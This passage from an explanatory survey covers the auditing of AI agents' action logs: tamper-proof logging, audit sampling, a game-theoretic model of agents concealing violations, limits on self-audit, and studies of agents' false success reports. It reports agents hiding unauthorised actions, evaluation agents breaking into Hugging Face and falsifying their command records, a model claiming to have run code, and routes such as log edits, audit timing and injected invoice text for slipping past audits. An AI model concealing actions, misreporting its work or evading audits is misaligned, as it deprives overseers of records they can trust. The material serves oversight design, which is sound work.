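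The approval fields would help with the unexplained payment at 09:10. In *Authority-Inference Separation in Agentic Finance*, a 2026 design for financial agents, each authorisation covers one exact action and links to evidence recorded after that action. A reader of such a log could see whether anyone had approved the specific payment of €9,800 to supplier B or only "payments to B" in general.

The order of logging and acting also matters. Shah and Kathrotia's software writes its log entry before it makes the transfer. If it crashes between the two steps, the log contains a payment that the bank lacks, and the routine will find this mismatch even if it only looks up logged payments. In the opposite order, a crash can leave a payment that the log lacks, which such a routine would miss. An entry written beforehand can't contain the result, so the harness should add a second entry afterwards.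 *Verifiability-First Agents* (Gupta, 2025) describes a suitable format, a signed receipt with the action's identifier, the tool, a hash of the arguments, a hash of the result and the time.

Shah and Kathrotia tested their records on 240 runs, half of which had injected faults. A log of tool calls alone exposed 16.7% of the violations. Simple program checks on all eight transfers exposed 91.7%, and adding model-based checks raised this to 98.3%. The researchers chose faults to match the failures their records were designed to expose, so detection in ordinary use may well be lower.

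### Keeping the routine out of the agent's reach

If the agent can alter the audit routine, a clean report means little. Operating-system designers dealt with the same problem in the 1970s, when James Anderson described the reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every attempt by a program to use a protected resource. It has to meet three requirements, which US federal security guidance still uses, as CSF Tools' *AC-25* shows:

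- It is tamper-proof, so the programs it governs cannot change it.
- It is always invoked, so no access avoids the check.
- It is small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

For an AI agent, the component that records each tool call should meet all three requirements. *Causality Laundering* (2026) describes one called ARM. It is the only connection between the model and its tools, it runs as a separate process, and its policy has four layers that a developer can test one at a time. The audit routine runs after the calls have happened, so "always invoked" here means that the agent cannot skip or postpone an audit.

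The "always invoked" property is easy to lose in practice. When Kodathala connected two agent systems to an authorisation gateway but left their built-in shell, file and web tools switched on, the model used those tools to perform the sensitive action and never contacted the gateway. The gateway's log could have been intact and still have had no entry for that action. Gupta's claim that an agent in his design cannot perform an undetected operation holds only if every route to the outside world passes through the software that signs the receipts.

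*Tether* (2026) presents a monitor for command-line agents, with a policy engine written and verified in Lean 4, a programming language in which a computer checks mathematical proofs. Monitoring shell commands is hard because their effects are often unclear from their text. Recomputing hashes and matching payment references is much simpler, so that part of an audit routine can be a program short enough for a person to read in full.

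Comparing free-text memories with the log usually takes a language model, which nobody can verify in this way. *Ring-0 by Default* (2026) also points out that a model used as a monitor sits outside the agent but still reads text from the action it judges. For example, an invoice could contain a hidden line stating that the accounts department has already reconciled the payment. A sensible precaution is to let the model raise alarms but never cancel one raised by the simple program. The routine should also store the model's prompt and answer so a person can review them.

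Kodathala's gateway keeps its policy, keys and log on a machine for which the agent has no credentials. An audit routine needs the same separation, with its own account that can read the log and the bank's ledger but can't make payments. It should also fetch the ledger directly from the bank, because the agent could alter a bank statement before passing it on. The harness needs permission to add log entries but not to change or delete them.

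Write-once storage prevents data from being overwritten or deleted until a set date, whereas a hash chain can only reveal deletions. The protection depends on who can lift the lock. Some cloud services offer one mode that a privileged administrator can override and a stricter one that no customer account can. Some also allow a newer version under the same name, so a reader who requests the latest version may get a forgery even though the original is still stored. Entries that were false when written are also locked in place.

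*Remote attestation.* Separate accounts don't help if someone has replaced the audit program itself. With remote attestation, a processor proves to a distant party which code it has loaded:

1. The processor computes a hash of the program as it loads it.
2. The distant party sends a fresh random number, so that nobody can reuse an old answer.
3. The processor signs the hash and the number with a key that its manufacturer vouches for.
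4. The distant party checks the signature and compares the hash with that of the approved program.

The firm's accountant could use this proof to confirm that the audit routine is the version both sides agreed on. The proof covers the code at the time of loading, but it doesn't show that the code is free of errors or that its inputs are complete, and it relies on the manufacturer. If an approved routine receives an incomplete bank statement, its report will be properly attested but wrong. Practical experience with AI audits is limited. The auditor AVERI used hardware attestation in a pilot test of Google's Gemini so that Google would not see the questions and AVERI would not see the model. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) notes that some things remained unverified and that the auditors still had to trust Google for part of the process.

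### What the agent may read and request

The audit still works if the agent can read the log. An agent that can look up the 09:05 line can correct its memory and avoid writing a misleading report. *Kairos* (2026) makes a similar point about a monitor that validates an agent's outside effects before allowing them. The monitor has to tell the agent about each refusal, because otherwise the agent continues as if the action had taken place.

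Reading the log carries some risk. Hidden text in an invoice is just as dangerous when the agent rereads it in the log, so the harness should mark such passages as outside content. An agent can also learn from the log which of its actions leave no entry.

The agent should also be able to request an audit, for example when a balance doesn't match its notes. These requests should add to the scheduled audits rather than replace them. Otherwise, the agent could use up the audit budget on periods when it did nothing wrong. Limiting requests and keeping a separate budget for scheduled audits prevents this.

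Write access is different, because each kind lets the agent hide an action without having to defeat the others:

- With access to the log, it can remove the refusal before the next anchor.
- With access to the routine, it can exclude one supplier from the comparison.
- With access to the schedule, it can make a payment just outside every audited period.
- With access to the alarms, it can leave the audit untouched and redirect the report to a mailbox that nobody reads.

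An agent can undermine the audit without bad intentions. If its task is to clear a list of errors, switching off a noisy alarm may look like progress. A person should therefore make any changes to the audit schedule or the alarms, and the log should record those changes like any other action.

### How many entries to check

A program can match every payment with the bank's ledger at almost no cost, so an auditor has no reason to sample payments. Reading what the agent did and why is far more expensive. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) describes an investigation in which the evaluation organisation METR had to go through about 1,300 agent transcripts and some 1.2 million file fragments from a message board. METR spent roughly $400,000 on AI models to read them and still had doubts about the models' reliability. An auditor usually has to sample for checks of this kind.

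Let *f* be the share of entries that are false. One randomly chosen entry is sound with probability 1 − *f*, and *k* independent choices are all sound with probability (1 − *f*)*ᵏ*. The chance of finding at least one false entry is therefore

*P* = 1 − (1 − *f*)*ᵏ*

| Share of false entries | 100 checks | 300 checks | 3,000 checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 63% | 95% | almost 100% |
| 0.1% | 10% | 26% | 95% |

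A 95% chance of finding at least one false entry takes about 3/*f* random checks, where *f* is the fraction of entries that are false. The formula assumes the auditor can draw the same entry twice, which makes little difference in a large log. If a log of 1,000 entries contains one false entry, checking 100 different entries gives a 10% chance of finding it, and a 95% chance takes 950 checks. Random sampling is still a good way to estimate how often an agent's records are wrong.

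The formula also assumes that the auditor recognises every false entry it reads. If it notices only half of them, *f* is effectively halved. When 1% of entries are false, 100 checks then have a 39% chance of catching at least one, instead of 63%.

To find missing entries such as the €1,500 payment, the auditor has to sample items from the outside record and look for each one in the log.

### When the agent responds to the audits

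An agent that expects an audit may change what it does, but the arithmetic treats false entries as unrelated to the audit. *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?* (Gans and Holden, 2026) presents an economic model of this case. The agent chooses between an authorised action and an unauthorised one, and if it picks the unauthorised one, it also chooses how much effort to put into concealing it. The agent's provider chooses how often to audit and how large the sanction is, where a sanction is a penalty in the objective that the provider trains the agent to pursue.

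A simplified version shows how the model works. Let *g* be the agent's gain from the violation, *c* the cost of concealing it, *p* the probability of an audit, *q* the probability that an audit finds the concealed violation, and *S* the sanction. If the authorised action is worth 0, the violation is worth

*g* − *c* − *p* × *q* × *S*

In an invented example, the sanction is 20 and an audit always finds an unconcealed violation. Concealing the violation reduces the violator's payoff by 4 and lowers the chance that an audit finds it to 20%.

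| Gain | Audit probability | Value of violating openly | Value of violating and concealing | Agent's best choice | Chance of being caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20% | 1 | 0.2 | Violate openly | 20% |
| 5 | 50% | −5 | −1 | Comply | – |
| 10 | 20% | 6 | 5.2 | Violate openly | 20% |
| 10 | 50% | 0 | 4 | Violate and conceal | 10% |

More frequent audits stop the agent with the smaller gain. The agent with the larger gain continues, but it now conceals the violation, and its chance of being caught falls from 20% to 10%. Gans and Holden prove more generally that stronger auditing deters some violations and increases concealment of the rest, so audits can catch a smaller share of the remaining violators. A firm that sees fewer alarms after doubling its audits therefore can't conclude that its agents are behaving better.

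The usual answer with people is a heavier penalty, but it can't exceed what the offender can pay. A provider can set an agent's penalty at any level. With a sanction of 400, auditing 10% of the time makes even the concealed violation worth −2, so the agent complies. Gans and Holden show that rare audits can deter every type of agent under three conditions: the evidence survives concealment, the agent can't find out in advance whether it will face an audit, and the sanction can exceed the loss of the task's reward.

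If the agent can erase the evidence completely at a loss of 4, then *q* is zero and the violation is worth 10 − 4 = 6, regardless of the sanction or how often audits happen. The provider has to raise the loss from erasure above 10, remove the means of erasure, or make compliance more attractive, for instance by giving the agent a credit of 7 for stopping and reporting that it can't complete the task. Write-once storage and a bank's ledger help because the agent can't easily erase either.

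Advance knowledge of the audit undermines heavy sanctions in a similar way. Suppose learning whether an audit is coming lowers the agent's payoff by 2, and the agent violates only when none is. At an audit probability of 10%, this strategy yields 0.9 × 10 − 2 = 7, and the sanction never applies. The provider would have to audit 80% of the time to make the strategy unprofitable. Rare audits with severe penalties are therefore most vulnerable to an agent that checks for them first.

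Gans and Holden apply the model to an incident of July 2026, in which agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation broke into parts of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Many of the agents already had the answers they were supposed to find, but expected a check on how they had obtained them, which OpenAI's grader did not make. Some worked out ways to make the record of their commands show different actions from those they had taken. In Gans and Holden's analysis, the evidence of the main violation survived, but the worst penalty the agents expected was disqualification, which would only lose them credit for a task they mostly couldn't solve anyway. The grader was also fixed in advance, so the agents had reason to investigate it.

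Nordqvist (2026), in *AI agent audits depend on records the agent cannot erase*, stresses that Gans and Holden's result is a theoretical prediction, not a measured failure rate. Their model assumes that the agent weighs gains against penalties, but they accept that a penalty written into an objective need not change which action a trained agent prefers. Penalties also don't prevent accidental errors. If compaction dropped the 09:05 refusal from the summary, no penalty would have kept it there, but comparing the memory with the log reveals the loss whatever its cause.

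An audit of past actions can easily meet the condition about advance knowledge, because the routine can wait until the harness has anchored a batch of entries before drawing a random sample from it. An agent that studies the routine can learn how often it checks entries, but when the agent makes a payment, it can't look up whether that entry will be checked because the sample hasn't been drawn yet.

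## Why an agent cannot vouch for its own record

The audit found the missing €1,500 because the routine could read the bank's ledger. No auditor could have found it from the harness's log alone. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao et al., 2026) proves a general version of this limit for any record that only the audited party writes.

They begin with what a claim must specify before anyone can check it: a policy, the actions and period it covers, the records to check it against, who writes those records, and a rule for reaching a verdict. "Our agent is safe" specifies none of these. For the firm in the example, a checkable claim would be "every payment the agent made between 09:00 and 09:15 settled an invoice in the accountant's register". Assume that the register is complete and lists only €4,200 due to A and €9,800 due to B.

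The auditor can return three verdicts:

- **Contradicted:** the records establish that the agent made at least one payment without an invoice.
- **Supported:** the records demonstrably cover every payment the agent made, and each one settled an invoice.
- **Undecidable:** the records establish neither. The auditor then names the record that is missing.

### Two mornings with the same log

In Zhao and colleagues' model, the audited party is the agent together with the team that runs it. The audited party writes its own log and may sign it. It can leave out actions, but it never logs an action it didn't take. An independent writer, such as the bank, accurately records whatever passes through it, and the audited party cannot alter or forge those records. A rule for reaching verdicts is sound if it returns "supported" only for true claims and "contradicted" only for false ones.

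Two different mornings fit this model:

| | Quiet morning | Irregular morning |
|---|---|---|
| Payments by the agent | €4,200 to A, €9,800 to B | €4,200 to A, €1,500 without an invoice, €9,800 to B |
| Harness's log | Six entries, including the payments to A and B | The same six entries |
| Bank's ledger | €4,200 and €9,800 | €4,200, €1,500 and €9,800 |
| The claim | True | False |

An auditor who reads only the log and the register sees the same text on both mornings, so a fixed rule gives the same verdict on both. That verdict has to be "undecidable", because "supported" would be wrong on the irregular morning and "contradicted" would be wrong on the quiet one.

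By Lemma 1 of the paper, if two possible histories leave the same records, and a claim is true in one and false in the other, then a sound rule that reads only those records must return "undecidable" in both. This holds however skilled the auditor is, and even if the auditor is the agent itself, as long as it remembers both mornings as "paid A and B, no problems".

Three corollaries follow.

Suppose an agent claims that every payment it made one morning had an invoice. If it made a payment without one and the harness didn't log it, the claim would be false, but the harness's records would be the same as if it were true. An auditor who reads only those records can therefore never return "supported", even when the agent did everything right. Adding the bank's ledger helps only with payments that the bank would see. If the agent can also use a company credit card, an unlogged card payment changes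 neither the log nor the ledger.

The harness writes the same six entries on both mornings, so the integrity checks (the hash chain, the signature and the accountant's anchor) are the same and pass on both. In an experiment in *Hearsay*, a hash chain over a harness's own log exposed none of 28 injected omissions and fabrications. *No Decision Without a Record* (2026) describes a control test of software that authorises agents' actions. A record went missing and the chain still verified, but a comparison with the decisions the client had received exposed the loss.

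Suppose the log had a line at 09:09 reading "a person approved the payment to B". The log would be the same whether a person gave that approval or the harness wrote the line without one, so the auditor needs a record of the approval from an independent writer. That record has to include the recipient and the amount, because a general approval of "payments to B" wouldn't show that anyone had agreed to €9,800.

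Instructing the agent to log everything doesn't get around these results. *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* (2026), which proposes signed records of research done by agents, argues that such instructions can't guarantee a complete record because a bug or a compromised operator could leave an action unlogged.

### Why refuting a claim is easier than supporting it

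Suppose the bank's ledger shows the €1,500 payment, the bank can attribute it to the agent, and the accountant's register has no matching invoice. Every history that fits these records includes a payment without an invoice, so the claim is false even if the firm loses the rest of its log.

Supporting the claim takes more evidence, because the auditor has to rule out improper payments that nobody has noticed. The auditor needs records that would include any such payment by the agent, and has to match every payment in those records with an invoice.

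A record that seems to contradict an agent's claim may not refute it. If an employee uses the same bank login as the agent, the ledger would be identical whether the agent or the employee had paid the €1,500, so by the lemma the claim about the agent is undecidable. Zhao and colleagues give a similar example in which an agent's signed log lists three emails with attachments and the mail gateway lists four from the same account. In another of their examples, a system has no approval on file for an email, but a storage migration destroyed the approval records for that hour. They judge this case undecidable too, since the approval may have existed.

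*Where Do Multi-Agent Systems Fail?* (Han, 2026) defines similar verdicts by considering every run that could have produced the available records. A violation is supported if it occurs in all of those runs, ruled out if it occurs in none, and unknown otherwise. Removing records can only enlarge the set of possible runs, so it can turn a definite verdict into "unknown" but can't reverse it. An auditor who reaches a definite verdict from part of the evidence can therefore rely on it when more genuine records turn up, provided they didn't treat a missing record as proof that nothing happened.

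When Han asked a language model to diagnose failures with a generic prompt, it often drew conclusions that the records did not support. The model largely avoided this when the prompt stated which records could establish a violation. An audit routine that uses a model should therefore give it the conditions for each verdict, including "undecidable".

The third verdict, "unknown", is also necessary when an auditor has a deadline. *Sound Distributed Runtime Verification under Incomplete Evidence* (Kekatos, Mitra and colleagues, 2026) studies monitors that collect evidence from several machines while an adversary can block messages but not forge them. It proves that no such monitor can always give a yes-or-no answer on time and never be wrong. In tests with a swarm of four surveillance robots, a central monitor without an "unknown" verdict wrongly reported compliance three times over nine violations,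 while one with that verdict never did.

### Testing the assumptions

The impossibility results hold even if the model is unrealistic in some respects. If the bank sometimes makes mistakes, or the agent sometimes logs actions it never took, more histories become possible, but the quiet morning and the irregular morning are still among them. The definite verdicts are more fragile, because a false assumption can make either of them wrong.

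The check assumes that the independent writer is accurate. If a bank records one payment twice, an honest agent could appear to have paid without an invoice. Lost entries are a bigger danger for a "supported" verdict. Numbering the entries helps to expose losses, because a ledger that goes from entry 41 to entry 43 is missing entry 42. Losing the last entry leaves no gap, so Kekatos and colleagues have each machine regularly report the highest number it has issued. Leaving out these reports cut traffic by less than 7%, but the monitor then wrongly reported compliance at 25 of 72 checks. With the reports, it made no such error.

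Numbering exposes a missing entry only if that entry was given a number. If the harness assigns the numbers, it can skip the €1,500 payment and number the other six entries from 1 to 6. *HANSARD* (2026), a design for investigating systems of several agents, therefore uses separate programs, which the agents can't influence, to record and number the events.

*The independent writer does not collude.* Zhao and colleagues count a mail gateway as independent if another team runs it. In their worked example, the firm's IT department supplies the gateway's log and its identity team supplies the approvals. These records are reasonable evidence against a faulty agent. They are much weaker evidence if a customer suspects the firm itself, because the same management controls every record. The customer would need a second record written by someone outside the firm, such as a bank or the recipients of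 the emails.

One assumption is that the independent writer sees every relevant action. This is difficult to establish because it requires knowing every route by which the agent can act. *HANSARD* places its recorders at model calls, tool calls, messages between agents, memory writes and delegation, but still assumes that no channels bypass them. A firm can make the assumption more plausible by narrowing the claim. For example, the bank's ledger is enough to support a claim about every payment from one account, but a claim about every payment the agent made also needs evidence that it had no other way to pay.

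The least realistic assumption is that the audited party never invents an action. Agents sometimes report steps they did not take, and a harness that writes its entry before acting can crash before the action happens. *No Decision Without a Record* reports a related problem in its own log, which recorded decisions rather than executed actions and included some that the client did not receive in time. People also falsify records. In *Record Sufficiency*, Brandes (2026) cites a survey of 100 practitioners, some of whom described colleagues doing so, and points out that a false record can pass every check that looks only at the record.

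If an agent can invent entries in its own log, an entry doesn't prove that the action took place. When there is no outside record of the action, an auditor may be unable to tell an invented entry from a true one.

### Older versions of the argument

Wittgenstein (1953) makes a similar point about human memory in *Philosophical Investigations*. He imagines someone who is unsure when a train leaves and checks by picturing the page of the timetable. The picture can confirm the memory only if the picture itself can be tested. Otherwise, he writes, the check is like buying "several copies of the morning paper" to make sure that the paper is right.

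Wittgenstein was discussing whether a person could define words for sensations privately, but his comparison suits an agent's notes well. If an agent writes a summary, a progress note and an email from the same faulty context, the three texts agree but are only one source. Han's experiments include a case of this mistake. Two independent reports, each with a weight of two, supported one answer, and two reports with a weight of three each supported another. The second pair were copies of a single news-agency story, so under the rules they counted once, and the first answer won four to three. In one run, the step that admits evidence counted both copies, so the wrong answer won six to four.

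Wittgenstein also asks why his right hand can't give his left hand money. The right hand can write a deed of gift and the left hand a receipt, but the practical consequences of a gift don't follow. An approval has the same defect when the same harness requests and grants it.

In 1921, Bertrand Russell pointed out that the world could logically have begun five minutes ago, with a population that "remembered" an unreal past. Remembering happens in the present, and nothing in it guarantees that the remembered event took place. Russell didn't find the hypothesis interesting as a real possibility and used it only to analyse memory. But a developer can create this situation for an AI agent by starting a new session with a context that describes a morning's work that never happened. The model will continue from there.

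*On remembering an unreal past* (1966) argues, in reply to Russell, that certain events can't be both remembered and recorded if they never happened. Even if this is true of the world as a whole, it doesn't protect an agent. The harness supplies both the agent's context and its log, so it can produce a memory and a matching record of a payment that never took place, though it can't produce the entry in the bank's ledger.

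Two theorems of mathematical logic set a seemingly similar limit on what a formal system can prove about its own soundness. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem states that a consistent formal system with enough arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency, although a proof from outside is often possible, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* explains. Löb's theorem, which the encyclopedia's *Provability Logic* derives, states that standard arithmetic can prove "if this statement is provable, then it is true" only for statements that it already proves. Neither theorem prevents an auditor from checking particular events against outside evidence, for example by comparing a log with a ledger.

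### Who audits the auditor

The lemma also applies to the auditor. A report of "no discrepancies" looks the same whether the auditor compared every payment or skipped the work. A second auditor who reads only these reports can't tell which happened, and neither can a third who reads only the second's reports.

The checking program may also be compromised in a way that its source code doesn't reveal. Thompson (1984), in *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, demonstrated this with a compiler, the program that turns source code into an executable:

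1. Thompson altered the compiler so that, when it compiled the login program of the Unix operating system, it added a secret password.
2. Thompson added a second alteration, which made the compiler insert both alterations whenever it compiled a new version of itself.
3. Thompson then removed both alterations from the compiler's source code. The executable kept putting them back, so the source looked clean while every new compiler carried the attack.

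According to Schneier on Security's *Countering "Trusting Trust"*, the victim of the experiment didn't notice the attack even after examining the executables, because the compiler had also tampered with the tool for examining them. Similarly, the firm's accountant could read and approve every line of a short audit routine, then run an executable that ignores one supplier. Thompson warned that such attacks become harder to detect at lower levels, such as the microcode inside a processor.

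Wheeler's 2009 dissertation, *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, proposes a defence that uses a second, unrelated compiler. The checker compiles the suspect compiler's source code with the second compiler, then uses the result to compile the same source code again. If the suspect executable corresponds to its source, the final result should match the executable bit for bit. A hidden addition shows up as a difference. The second compiler can have faults, as long as it doesn't contain the same attack.

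In a mailing-list thread, Evron (2009) wrote that the chain of trust continues beyond the compiler until people take something on faith. Wheeler answered that the test can treat other components as part of the "compiler". This extends the protection to those components, but whoever runs the test still has to trust that the two toolchains don't contain the same attack.

An audit of an agent's log can't end the regress either, but it can reduce what a reader has to trust. Anyone with the log, the anchor and the bank's ledger can use their own program to recompute the hashes and match the payments, without having to trust the auditor for those steps. A small audit program and remote attestation of the running code reduce the trust needed for the rest of the audit.

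The firm can also test the auditor by having the accountant arrange a small payment that the harness doesn't log. The payment should look ordinary so that the auditor can't recognise the test. If the next audit report omits the payment, that is evidence that the auditor skipped the work or can't do it. Zhao and colleagues suggest a broader test of their method, with planted violations and deliberately deleted records, but haven't carried it out.

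Adding witnesses helps if they fail independently. *Notarized Agents* (2026) describes a system in which the services that receive an agent's requests issue signed receipts, and it recommends sending each receipt to several independent logs. A dishonest log can then hide a receipt only by colluding with all the others. Suppose each of three witnesses has a 10% chance of missing a given payment. If their failures are independent, the chance that all three miss it is 0.1³, or 0.1%. Now add a 2% chance that a single event, such as the theft of a shared administrator password, disables all three. The chance that all three miss the payment rises to 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.001, or about 2.1%, and adding more witnesses with the same password cannot bring it below 2%.

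A dishonest witness can also invent a payment. If a single report is enough to refute a claim, adding witnesses makes false accusations easier. If three witnesses each see every payment and at most one is dishonest, the auditor can require two matching reports. At least two honest witnesses will report any real payment, but only the dishonest one will report an invented payment.

### What self-checks do well

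An agent that checks its own record can still catch many honest mistakes. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) compares coding agents' reports with their session logs. One agent reported "All tests pass" although its log contained only file reads and text searches. Another reported uploading its changes, but its log contained no upload command. The paper suggests that the agents may well have believed these reports. Checking each report against the log before sending the report would have caught both errors, and the first agent could then have run the tests.

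Self-checks also find internal contradictions. In the payments example, the agent could have noticed that "no problems" conflicts with the logged refusal, without waiting for the bank's ledger. An agent's own log can also help refute a claim. In one of Zhao and colleagues' examples, the log lists the agent as the sender of an email for which the firm has no record of approval.

How much a clean log says about hidden payments depends on why entries go missing. Suppose that on 1% of mornings the agent makes one payment without an invoice. If the harness makes only honest mistakes and logs 95% of these payments, then a log without one lowers the probability to

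0.01 × 0.05 / (0.01 × 0.05 + 0.99) ≈ 0.05%

If the harness leaves out every such payment, a clean log is equally likely on good and bad mornings, and the probability stays at 1%. The firm can't tell from the log which case it is in. It has to compare earlier logs with the bank's ledger to estimate how often the harness leaves out payments.

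## Experiments on how well agents know what they did

An agent can correct its own record only if it can recognise its mistakes. How well it recognises them varies with the task, how clearly its tools signal failure, and whether it can still read the original record of what happened.

### False reports of success

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) calls a run a "false success" when the agent reports completing a task but the system's data shows that it didn't. For example, an airline agent might tell a customer that it has processed a $686 refund when the database has no record of one.

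Advani examined 9,876 public runs of tau2-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service, by agents from eight model families. A program compared the final database with the state that each task required. Of the 1,730 runs that failed, 616 ended with the agent reporting success. That is 36% of the failures and 6% of all runs. If every successful run also ended with a report of success, about 7% of such reports would have been false.

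False successes made up 13% of failures for GPT-5.2 and 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, a model trained to reason at length before it answers. The Qwen model often reasoned that an action should have worked instead of checking whether it had.

False successes made up almost half of the failures in the airline and retail tasks but only 3% in telecom, where the simulated customer could independently check the state of the system. This fits the argument for a second source of evidence, but telecom was the only setting with such a check, and it differed from the airline and retail tasks in other ways.

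On AppWorld, a benchmark of everyday tasks in apps, agents claimed success in 75.8% of the failed runs in which they reported a status. These agents used older models such as GPT-4o.

Having a second model read the run did little to catch these reports. Advani measured five judge models by AUROC, the probability that a judge rates a random false success as more suspicious than a random real one. Guessing scores 0.5, and the best judge scored 0.64, while a simple classifier based on word frequencies scored 0.83 on unfamiliar tasks. The judges tended to treat a confident closing message as evidence of success. When each method flagged 10% of runs, the classifier found 72% of the false successes and the best judge found 13%, although half of the classifier's alarms were false. For high-stakes tasks, Advani recommends checking the outside state directly.

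Some false reports begin with an unclear answer from a tool. Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026), in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, made Gemini 2.5 Flash look up a value, such as an account balance, with a tool that never returned a usable one. They classed a response as dishonest if it presented a value anyway or blamed a restriction that didn't exist. That label describes the output and doesn't require any intent to deceive. Across 688 test items, 14.1% of responses were dishonest, but the rate varied sharply with the kind of failure:

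| What the tool returned | Dishonest responses |
|---|---|
| Status "ok", value redacted | 45.3% |
| Status "ok", value corrupted | 23.3% |
| Status "ok", data out of date | 18.6% |
| Status "ok", required field missing | 14.0% |
| Status "ok", empty result | 8.1% |
| Status "ok", response cut off | 3.5% |
| Status "error", server failure or timeout | 0% |

The model reported failures accurately when the tool explicitly signaled them, but made mistakes when it had to infer them from the contents of the tool's output. A payment tool that returns "ok" with an unreadable reference number is therefore more likely to cause a false report than one that crashes.

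Agents can also report actions for which they made no tool call. In April 2025, the research organisation Transluce described an early case in *Investigating truthfulness in a pre-release o3 model*. The OpenAI model had no tool for running code in these tests, but it often told users that it had run code, in one case on a laptop outside ChatGPT. It frequently defended these claims when users questioned them. Transluce proposed missing memory as one possible cause. The software removed the model's reasoning from earlier turns, so when a user asked how it had reached an answer, the model had no record of the process and could only construct a plausible account.

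OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) reports that the two models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most of the company's alignment tests, but in two tests they were more likely to fail to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI added instructions to Codex that substantially reduce these omissions.

### Whether a model recognises its own output

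If a model could tell its own past output from text that someone else had inserted, it would have some evidence about its past beyond the words in its context. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, a study that Anthropic first released in 2025, tested this with prefills, which are words that someone else puts into the model's reply:

1. Lindsey showed the model a sentence and asked for the word that came to mind.
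2. Instead of letting the model answer, Lindsey inserted a random word, such as "bread", as its reply.
3. Lindsey then asked whether the model had meant to say that word.

Models usually answered, correctly, that the inserted word was an accident. Lindsey then repeated the test while altering the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. Adding the pattern for "bread" while the model read the original sentence made Claude Opus 4.1 more likely to accept the word as intended, and it invented a reason for having said it. Adding the pattern after the inserted word had no similar effect.

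This suggests that the model draws on a representation of what it was about to say, as well as on how well the word fits the sentence. But the same experiment shows that this evidence can be falsified, since the model accepted a word it had not chosen.

Lindsey also asked models directly whether they noticed an added concept. Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept in about 20% of trials, with no false alarms in 100 control trials. Later work suggests this figure may understate what models can detect. *Latent Introspection* (2026) found signs of detection in a model's middle layers that weakened before reaching the output. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) cites an experiment in which additional training raised detection to 95.5%.

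It is less clear what the models detect. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026), open models often detected that something had changed but named the wrong concept, frequently "apple". *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) examines whether such a model represents its own internal state or merely reacts to an irregularity. A model that only detects irregularities could alert an auditor to a problem with a record, but it couldn't identify what had happened.

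Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, studied how a model decides whether someone prefilled the start of its answer. They gave Llama 3.1 70B a question, such as "Think of a food", and then asked whether its answer had been prefilled, for example with "Haggis is". The researchers then replaced the stored intermediate results for the question with those from a request specifically about haggis. The model now reported no prefill, apparently because the inserted text matched the plan in those results. The replacement worked even when made after the model had finished its answer, so the model seems to compare the text with the plan only when asked.

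*Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (Wang, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on longer tasks. The researchers first collected harmless preferences that a model expressed consistently, such as independent games over blockbusters. They then inserted text arguing for the opposite choice into the model's reasoning, its answer or an earlier turn, and asked whether it had written everything itself. Claude Opus 4.5 noticed 9–35% of the insertions, depending on where they were, and never denied writing text that was its own. With more explicit prompting, it noticed 95% of insertions in its reasoning. Models often returned to their usual preference without identifying the insertion, so such a return is not reliable evidence that a model has recognised tampering.

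On programming tasks, GPT-5.2 and some Gemini models were also more likely to claim successful runs as their own than failed ones. Claude Opus 4.6 disowned almost every run, including most of its own successful ones. Some judgments relied on hidden formatting tags that the test software had added. When the researchers asked models only to continue an altered conversation, the models almost never mentioned the alteration.

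In the payments example, the firm might ask its agent whether it made the €1,500 payment. A "no" would be weak evidence, because the agent might deny making the payment just because it looks like a mistake. The agent can also compare the payment with an earlier plan only if it still has the text from which the model formed that plan, or the stored results computed from that text. Both may be gone after compaction or in a new session.

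### The same error under a different label

Models are better at pointing out errors in text that appears to come from someone else. A harness sends a model its input as messages with role labels, such as user, assistant or tool. In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) tested whether the label alone affects how well models find errors. They inserted a false step, such as 5 × 16 = 96, into the model's reasoning and kept only tasks on which the model went on without correcting it. They then asked the model to audit its reasoning. In some conditions, they also repeated the false step verbatim as a user message, a tool result or a system message marked as memory.

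The experiment covered 12 combinations of model and task type, with 30 tasks in each. In 10 of the combinations, at least one outside label significantly increased how often the model explicitly rejected the error, by 23 to 93 percentage points. For Qwen2.5-72B on arithmetic, the rate was 16.7% when the error appeared only in the model's own reasoning and 70% when the model also saw it as a memory.

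Repeating a claim also draws attention to it, so the researchers tested the effect of repetition separately. Repeating the claim within the model's own reasoning barely helped. Putting it in a neutral wrapper without a role label raised Qwen's rate from 16.7% to 40%, which suggests that part of the gain came from marking the claim as a distinct item and the rest from the role. General warnings that earlier thoughts might contain errors helped much less, reaching 23.3% at best.

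Relabelling improved the reporting of errors but didn't significantly improve final answers, because models often silently recalculated the right answer even when they didn't reject the false step. This still helps an audit, which needs models to report the discrepancy. The models date from 2024 and 2025. Some reasoning models already caught most errors without relabelling, and DeepSeek-R1 caught all of them in a small test.

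*Self-Correction Bench* (2025) found a similar gap across 14 non-reasoning models. When an error they could correct in a user's message was planted in their own text, they failed to correct it 64.5% of the time on average. For errors the models had made themselves, the experiment could show only that they had the knowledge to catch at least 4.3–10.8%. The 64.5% figure is therefore for planted errors and shouldn't be taken as the rate in ordinary work.

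An audit routine should present an agent's notes as a separate document to examine, instead of asking the agent to reconsider its own thoughts. The surrounding instructions also matter. In Chen, Su and colleagues' tests on Qwen, the model adopted a false claim labelled as memory in 3.3% of cases, but in 70% when instructed to treat the memory as true and not verify it. A harness that introduces saved notes as established facts may therefore remove the benefit of labelling them as memory.

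### Checking a lesson against the original run

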